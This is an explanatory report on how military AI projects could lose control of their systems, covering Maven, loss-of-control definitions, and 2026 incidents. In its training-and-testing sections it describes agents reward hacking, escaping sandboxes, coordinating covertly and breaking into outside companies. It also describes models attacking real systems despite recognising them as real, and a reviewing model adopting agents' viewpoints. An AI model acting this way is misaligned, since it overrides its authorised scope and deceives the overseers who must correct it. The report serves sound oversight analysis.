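# How a military AI project could lose control of its system, and who is responsible for the decision to continue

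## What a military AI project is and what it means to lose control of one

A military AI project is a government's work to acquire, test, deploy and maintain an artificial intelligence system for its armed forces. The system might be a drone that picks its own targets, software that finds vehicles in satellite images, or a language model that drafts supply orders. The best-documented projects belong to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War). The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies that also sell chatbots to the public.

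The people responsible for a military AI system lose control of it when they can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain its unauthorised actions in time to matter. There is often some warning. A decision to continue is a choice to keep training, testing or using the system after evidence of danger has appeared. People can make that choice openly or by just letting the work continue.

### The stages, and who is there

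| Stage | What happens | Who is present |
|---|---|---|
| Training or purchase | A supplier (the company that provides the model, or the system built on it) trains a model and the government buys it; now and then the government trains its own | Supplier, programme manager |
| Testing | Testers try the system against its requirements, at first in development and later in conditions closer to combat | Testers, supplier, programme manager, a few operators |
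| Fielding | The programme hands the system to military units for real use | Programme manager, commanders, operators |
| Use | Operators run the system on tasks a commander has set | Commander, operators, often the supplier's staff |
| Updating | The supplier or the programme changes the model, its tools or its permissions while units go on using it | Supplier, programme manager; operators may see only a new version |

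The programme manager is responsible for a project's cost and schedule. The commander is responsible for what a unit does with the system, and the operator is the person at the screen. Hardly anyone sees all five stages. Testers have usually moved on by the time a unit uses the system in action, so someone who watched it fail in a trial may never meet the person who later relies on it.

Some bodies, however, cover several stages. For American drones and other autonomous systems, National Law Review names a Pentagon office for development testing and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment, with the army, navy and air force doing most of the buying. The same task force therefore judges whether a system works in the field and deploys it.

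### What the American forces have now

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI software, grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Google worked on the project early and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and remains the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. In the same program, the operator selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Users can also ask language models questions, get proposed courses of action from them and set up their own assistants.

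*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports defense officials' claim that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war there. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many people were working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The whole Marine Corps has had access since October 2026. An administrative message quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, which means the supplier is involved in operating the system as well as selling it.

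Commercial models reach the forces by other routes too. On 1 May 2026 (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026), the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Impact Level 6, one of the two network tiers, handles information up to the secret level (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work, had over 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months.

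For questions of control, an agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction at each step. Probably not all of those hundreds of thousands fit this description. One official said that GenAI.mil did not let them build agents at all (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), although a Pentagon task force had been teaching sailors to build them in July.

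The same article covers a large update to a system in use, the replacement of Maven's language model, which had been Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then labelled the company a supply chain risk. (An appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).) In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models "months ago".

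The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a combatant command, a top-level organisation that plans and runs operations for a region or for one function across all the forces (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*). It would cover drones, robots and AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in statute. According to National Law Review, however, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the budget and buying powers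 Hegseth wants may need legislation.

### What counts as losing control

The definition of loss of control above adapts one from an opinion article in Eurasia Review, *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. It is a proposal for defence organisations, and no army has adopted it as doctrine. It is useful because it ties failure to the system's authorised scope, meaning the actions, targets, networks and times that somebody has permitted, and because it does not require proof that the machine meant to defy anyone.

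Here is an invented logistics example, modelled on one in the same article. An army uses an agent to reroute fuel convoys. At 06:00 the duty officer discovers that one depot has been reporting fuel it does not have, and she orders the agent to stop rerouting. Her screen shows "suspended". But the agent had already passed part of the job to a second service, which books trucks from a civilian haulage firm, and the agent keeps changing the bookings through that service. Once the trucks leave at 08:00, nobody can call them back.

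If the officer spots the live bookings at 07:30 and gets the haulage firm to freeze the account, the agent has exceeded its authorised scope but people have contained it. Several test incidents in 2026 also ended this way. If she finds out at 09:00, control has failed for that operation, even though one phone call two hours earlier would have been enough to contain the agent.

Before 06:00 the agent had sent some trucks to the wrong place because it relied on the depot's figures. That mistake may have done real damage, but the agent was doing a job it had permission to do, and the officer could still have overruled it.

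A server that dies at 05:00 and leaves the convoys standing is a mechanical breakdown, not a loss of control. Some malfunctions can cause both. Suppose the bookings kept changing after 06:00 only because a jammed queue was resending old orders. The agent would have no unintended goal, but the officer still could not stop the trucks, so control would have failed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls such faults "pure malfunctions" and treats them as a possible trigger for loss of control, alongside misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

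An example of deliberate misuse would be a corrupt quartermaster telling the agent to send fuel to a buyer in town. The agent obeys, so the quartermaster is in full control of it, but his commander is not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the original case, the duty officer has lost control of the bookings, but a general who can cut the haulage firm off the network may still have it. A report that "control was lost" is therefore incomplete unless it names who lost it.

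### Three grades

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a way to tell small failures from large ones. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic loss. They plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic loss as a proxy for both, and derived three grades of failure from the plot.

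**Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can contain fairly easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. A deviation could be fuel going to the wrong depots for a day until someone freezes the haulage account. The real cases of recent years are also deviations. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that had a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

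**Bounded loss of control** means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios are in this category. For the logistics agent, this could mean that allied ordering systems, port schedules and ammunition trains all take their data from the altered bookings and pass on the errors mid-campaign. Staff have to take whole networks offline and run supply by telephone for weeks. An offensive collapses and the losses run to billions, but staff eventually regain control of the system.

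**Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard case. The other four scenarios are examples of it. A fuel-routing agent would cause it only through a chain of further disasters, such as a collapsing front, then a nuclear exchange, then a winter that ruins farming worldwide. Stix and colleagues do not try to estimate how likely any such scenario is. This grade is of little practical use to someone running a supply system.

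Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They argue that the literature reserves the term for larger events and that using it more loosely invites false alarms. A commander has grounds to object, because a battalion stranded without fuel under fire costs far less than $1.4 billion. The method also uses one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show an event that is small but very hard to stop, such as the 09:00 version of the logistics case. Stix and colleagues concede that money may not be the perfect proxy. It seems best to use the time-bound definition to decide whether control failed, and the grades to describe how much damage followed.

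Official definitions of loss of control classify the same cases differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, includes the fuel trucks. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes them.

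### "Controllability" in American policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, defines a property that a system should have before any loss of control. This property, controllability, is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". National security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, and also reliable (it performs as required under given conditions), robust (it holds up outside the conditions it was built for) and steerable (people can shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives). The agent's mistake over the false depot figures would be a failure of reliability or robustness, while the bookings that would not stop are a failure of controllability.

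The word "outcomes" is useful in that definition because an officer who watches only her screen would see "suspended" and miss what the trucks are actually doing. But the definition sets no deadline. Staff who notice the misdirected fuel at 09:00 and correct the next day's routes have monitored an outcome and taken corrective action, so the system arguably meets the definition, even though control failed on the morning it was needed. The White House also ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, and those methods could include time limits.

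The definition also doesn't indicate scale, and it can hardly do so, because controllability describes a system in ordinary operation, while Stix and colleagues grade events by their consequences. A system can lack controllability for years with no deviation on record because nobody has needed to stop it.

The definition also does not specify who holds the ability. Other parts of the memorandum are plainly aimed at suppliers, and require agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements protect the government's control from vendors, but they do not help the duty officer.

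### Why nobody may have decided to continue

A running system keeps running without an order. Stopping it takes someone with the authority to do so and a reason they can defend afterwards.

In the fuel convoy example, an hour before the officer's order, a clerk has noticed two odd bookings and made a note of them. The supplier's engineer sees heavy traffic to the haulage firm and puts it down to a busy week. The programme manager is preparing next month's update, and the commander assumes that the testers covered all this. Each of them has some of the evidence, but none of them has to decide whether the project should continue. It continues anyway, and an investigator who later looks for the decision will find no document that names the person responsible for it.

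Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, found that as agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it happened, and a decision is difficult to record if nobody can say when it was due.

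Missing evidence has much the same effect. The Eurasia Review article argues that an organisation may carry on because it cannot prove that anything dangerous is happening, when it should have to show that the system's authority is still justified and enforceable. Units in combat lose data all the time, and halting at every gap in the logs would also get people killed. The article recommends cutting the system's permissions in proportion to the doubt and switching to a safer, tested mode. This seems right, but it depends on somebody having built and rehearsed that mode in advance.

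Maven shows how far use of a system can run ahead of formal decisions about it. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, but the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, did not order officials to make it a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, until March 2026. He gave them until the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* quotes a Pentagon official who, when asked about the change in August, replied that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Officials had signed contracts and licences all along, but they could approve a licence without asking whether the evidence so far supported continuing.

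Updates can also go ahead without anyone treating them as decisions to continue. According to the Eurasia Review article, any new model, added tool or wider permission should trigger a reassessment before the system's authority grows. When Michael spoke to Vincent and other reporters about replacing Maven's language model, he talked about speed, what users liked and the danger of relying on one vendor. These are reasons for choosing a product, and if everyone sees a change as a purchase, they may never consider whether the project should continue.

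Stopping also gets harder as a system replaces others. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief estimates Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An officer who wanted to switch Maven off would have to say what the unit should immediately use instead.

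## How control could be lost during training and testing

Training and testing should be the easiest time to stop a project, because nobody depends on the system yet. But this is also when people know least about what the system will do, and testers often switch off its safeguards to find out. In July 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These disclosures are the best evidence of what can go wrong, as no comparable military incident is public.

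A military project could lose control in a similar way if it trained a system on a score that only stands in for the real goal, or if its test network had a connection that nobody had noticed. It could also lose control by letting models help build and judge their successors, or by excluding reviewers who would have spotted the problem. These problems can combine, as some of them did at OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

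OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how good its newest models were at hacking. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software weakness into a working attack. To find the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. It put each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct connection to the internet.

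The sandboxes shared one service, which supplied software packages, and agents began using it to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents got into parts of Hugging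 Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, according to METR, which studied their messages and recorded reasoning. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's own report also describes agents looking for solutions online. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that they had developed a universal cheat within four hours. They had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check how each of them had obtained its answer, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool that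 check. OpenAI was not using any such check, and the agents could have received a perfect score by handing in their answers.

The attack faded partly by chance. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own tests with the break-in until 20 July. By the time-bound definition of loss of control, OpenAI lost control of these agents for several days. The harm would probably count only as a "deviation" on Stix and colleagues' scale.

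### Rewarding a stand-in for the goal

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. The score only approximates what the developers want. Suppose the army trained its fuel-convoy agent on the share of depots that report full tanks at 06:00. The agent could raise that share by delivering fuel where units need it, but it could also send all the fuel to small depots that fill up quickly, or change the hour at which a depot reports. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score in ways the developers did not intend. If the developers look only at the score, the agent will seem to be improving, and they will send it on to the next stage without correcting the behavior.

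After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had been rewarding this kind of behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and got a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no function for this. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time that way and also got a reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed the surrounding systems more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

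Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot earn the score honestly, and whose training has discouraged it from giving up, has little left to try except cheating. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board.

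The early sign to look for is an agent that keeps going when it should report that it is stuck. On 8 May, two months before the attack, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to break through to the internet and failed. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note for any other agents that might be around: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A military project could test for this behaviour by mixing a few impossible tasks into training and checking which agents report that they are stuck.

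Evidence from military systems is thinner. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, warns that a military agent trained on proxy measures could ignore rare situations or learn to deceive its evaluators. It gives no case in which this has happened. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines software that would help crews defend against aircraft and missiles. It lists training data that is "faulty, old, or meaningless" among the hazards. Its ship-defence scenario considers this hazard both when a hostile attack is coming in and when the ship might attack something that is not hostile. Old data are also a proxy, because they stand in for the conditions of the next war,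 and a system can learn them perfectly and still make mistakes when those conditions differ.

OpenAI calls its incident "an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. It reports that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software of its public products. This is a serious objection to applying the incident to military systems, because a military customer would normally receive a system closer to the public products than to the research model. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the incident, and describes some of them as preliminary.

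The conditions behind the incident also seem less rare than the word "outlier" suggests. OpenAI set impossible tasks by accident in May and then ran a test full of them in July. Missing files and dead connections are common on military networks, and armies want systems that don't give up easily. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". The attack was probably an outlier in size, but the habits behind it probably were not, since OpenAI found them growing in its ordinary training.

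### Tests with a way out

Engineers who seal off a test network usually have to make exceptions for software updates, a contractor's server, or a feed of realistic data. Each exception looks harmless, and each team may assume that another has checked where it leads. An agent under test then tries every connection it can reach because one of them might help with its task. If any connection leads outside the test network, the agent is soon working on real systems.

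At OpenAI the exception was the package service. Staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack, as the company's own timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and use of the message board at around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
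| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control, shut the service down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and link them to the break-in |

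Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to see the signs and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 27 June the on-call staff decided to continue. They knew agents were using the package service as a message board and judged that this was no reason to stop.

The restart on 7 July is harder to classify. Staff had repaired the flaws they knew about, so they believed they had dealt with the danger. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were cooperating. They treated the episode as a software flaw, and the agents found another within about a day.

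After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Anthropic's model, Claude, gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and fetch a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that supplied the test environment. Claude therefore did not have to break out of the environment to reach the real companies, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

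Three versions of Claude were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars gave the year as 2026.
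- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic argues that these cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, since the models had false information and pursued only the task they had been given. This explanation fits the research model fairly well but fits Opus 4.7 badly, and Anthropic says that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. The distinction might not matter much in a military trial, because a system that mistakes a fishing boat for a simulated target can sink it without having any aim of its own.

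Such failures appear to be rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In a security update at the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days, and at that scale a rare failure can appear in a single batch. A lack of reports from possible victims is also weak evidence that no intrusion has occurred. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but nobody noticed it until late July, and neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion.

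Shared services are certainly a risk in a military project too, and so are misunderstandings between contractors, since the Pentagon also depends on suppliers, including OpenAI. However, the companies were testing models without their usual safeguards and had told them to hack something. An agent that plans fuel deliveries is not told to hack anything, and whether it keeps the commercial product's safeguards would depend on the contract and on how the programme sets it up.

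An agent that strayed on a classified network would be less likely to reach a company like Hugging Face and more likely to reach another military system, where the damage could be worse. Later military tests are supposed to resemble combat, so testers deliberately connect the system to real radios, sensors and units. Because they can't rely on the network being closed, they need a complete list of its connections and a way to cut each one.

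### Models that help to build and judge their successors

AI developers use models to produce training data, grade answers and search test records for signs of trouble. This saves human work but can also spread mistakes. For example, a supplier might use its current model to grade practice plans from the next fuel-convoy agent. If the grader tends to approve plans that look thorough but leave no fuel for the return journey, the new agent will learn to write plans like that. A model closely related to the grader might then test the new agent and find nothing wrong, and a year later the new agent might be grading plans itself. People who checked a sample of the results each time could miss the flaw because the plans look thorough.

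The OpenAI case shows parts of this chain. OpenAI trained its research model during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board and access to the internet. It then wiped the board, but the day after testing resumed, agents running on that model built a new one by a different method. The habit had probably become part of the model, so repairs to the network could not remove it. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. The problem had passed from one model to another without any training.

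OpenAI now plans to filter model-generated training data more strictly and to test internal models used to teach other models. That seems sensible, but nobody outside the company knows how far the problem had already spread. METR's investigation did not cover whether the research model would eventually have contributed to commercial models, for example by generating their training data.

METR had trouble judging agents' behavior in its own investigation. It had about 1,300 agent records, most of them extremely long, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description.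 The model's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second analysis, the model suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

A project would first notice this kind of failure when a person checks a sample by hand and disagrees with the model's verdict. That depends on someone having the time and skill to check. METR's staff had both, but still took some time to realise that the model had left a large amount of data out of an early chart.

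This is far from a self-sustaining loop in which models design, train and approve their successors without people, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes one. People at OpenAI chose the tests, launched the runs and could shut the research model down afterwards. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors its AI analysts made. Systems with such poor judgement would struggle to keep improving one another for long without help.

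The more immediate danger is that people delegate to AI because they have no practical alternative. METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI assistance, and a defence programme with a deadline would face the same pressure. Some delegation would be reasonable. In OpenAI's test of a reviewing model it already offers to customers, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined. A programme could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by taking its grader from a different supplier. It would then need a rule for handling disagreements, because Cruz and colleagues warn that a defence system whose recommendation conflicts with another AI's may choose the wrong action and let a threat through.

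### Secrecy that keeps reviewers out

A military project has good reasons to restrict who can see its test results. But most of the people who still have access either built the system or need it to arrive on time. They know their own system well but may not know how similar ones have failed elsewhere, so a strange entry in the logs can look like a glitch to them. The restrictions also keep the logs from people who would have recognised the problem.

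Public disclosure helped companies identify and investigate break-ins in July 2026. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and by the next day had found all three of its break-ins, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July also helped. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, they contacted the company, compared details and realised that both were probably investigating the same event. If a similar break-in crossed from one classified programme into another, the staff of the two programmes might not be allowed to compare evidence.

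A project can also admit reviewers but keep them away from the important questions. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, and the agreed list of seven questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The company could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that some of its drafting choices were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A list of forbidden questions is an early sign of trouble that anyone can see before any harm occurs.

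METR started with about 285 agent records and pointed out the gaps. OpenAI later supplied a fuller set of 1,196, which changed METR's findings and led it to significantly expand and revise its report. According to The Decoder, METR also wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused an incident of this sort. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

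Secrecy does not explain everything, though. On 27 June OpenAI's staff saw the alert, traced it to the right test and still advised against stopping. Outside reviewers with the same information might have done the same. METR arrived only after the attack, so its work cannot show that outside review would have prevented it. Publishing everything would also carry risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that some safety information could help malicious actors, and gives this as a reason for letting outside evaluators see material that the company will not publish.

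Anthropic has started to do this. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). They can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement began only in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether it catches anything that Anthropic's staff would have missed. A defence ministry could copy it with security-cleared reviewers. They would need access to the training records as well as the finished system, and to report to someone other than the programme manager.

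Such reviewers would matter more in a military project than at a company, because outsiders have so little other evidence. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can detect less as an organisation moves its AI from commercial cloud services to computers it runs itself, and that much of the most useful evidence is in private logs. Hugging Face could at least detect the break-in to its systems and tell the public. If an agent on a classified network broke into another classified system, the public and the engineers testing the next model might never hear of it.

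## How control could be lost in military use

In military use, an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Deciding to stop the system also becomes much harder once a unit is using it. OpenAI could halt a test run without anyone outside the company noticing, but a commander who halts a targeting system during a campaign has to find another way to choose that day's targets.

A military could lose control of an AI system if operators approve its recommendations too fast to judge them, or if two armies' automated systems react to each other faster than anyone can step in. Agents might keep working after an officer has stopped the system that gave them their tasks. A unit might depend on a system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off, and an enemy might corrupt the data or the model. The public evidence is strongest for hasty approval. For the other dangers, it consists largely of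 invented scenarios and incidents at AI companies.

### Approving targets too fast to judge them

A targeting system proposes targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one to catch mistakes. When proposals arrive faster than she can check them, she begins to look closely only at the ones that seem odd. If those usually turn out to be fine, she looks at fewer of them, and after a few weeks she approves most proposals without checking them, although the log still has a human approval for every strike.

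Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, makes this more likely. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common objections to decision-support software. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) raises particular concern about language models, because a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates encourages officers to defer to it. It cites HalluLens, a test on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. But HalluLens dates from 2025 and tests what chatbots know, so its results don't show how often image-recognition software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. Wood and colleagues warn against applying criticisms of one kind of AI to another.

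According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and the book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 in a day.

The table below converts these figures, and the officials' earlier claim of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, into review time. The assumed staffing is 5 or 20 people on duty at all hours, who only review targets, with one person reviewing each target.

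| Published figure | Average interval | Time per target with 5 reviewers | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 7 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2 min 53 s | 14 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 min 13 s | 21 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5,000 in one day | 17 seconds | 1 min 26 s | 6 minutes |

Twenty-nine minutes could be enough to check a known air base against a recent photograph, but seven minutes probably isn't enough to find out whether a building has changed hands since the last photograph. The real times would be shorter, because targets come in bunches and people take breaks. Requiring two people to review each target would halve the time available for each review.

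These figures do not prove that approval became a formality in Iran, because planners may have prepared and checked many of the first day's targets before the war. The figure of 5,000 equals 38% of all the strikes in the campaign, so it may include targets that the software proposed but the forces did not hit.

Control depends partly on staffing. To give each of 1,000 daily targets a full hour of review, a command would need about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 125 people in three shifts. Qualified reviewers may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field that declined during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He could barely fill these jobs even in 2017. Pentagon investigators have reportedly named overreliance on Maven as one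 cause of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A commander could look for this problem in the approval log. If the time per approval keeps falling and reviewers rarely reject anything, they may have stopped checking, or the software may just be good. To find out which, the commander would need to put a few known mistakes in the queue and count how many the reviewers approve. Without a test like this, requiring a human to approve every strike is weak protection. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026.

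### The report about the Chinese ship

The best public example of a failed check involves an analyst's chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

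The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who gave a chatbot information from a ship's manifest, other public material and classified signals intelligence. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out to the forces. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered the mistake.

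The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) shows that the whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Many outlets have repeated it, but they all rely on CNN, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear what checks, if any, the report had passed before it reached the people planning the operation.

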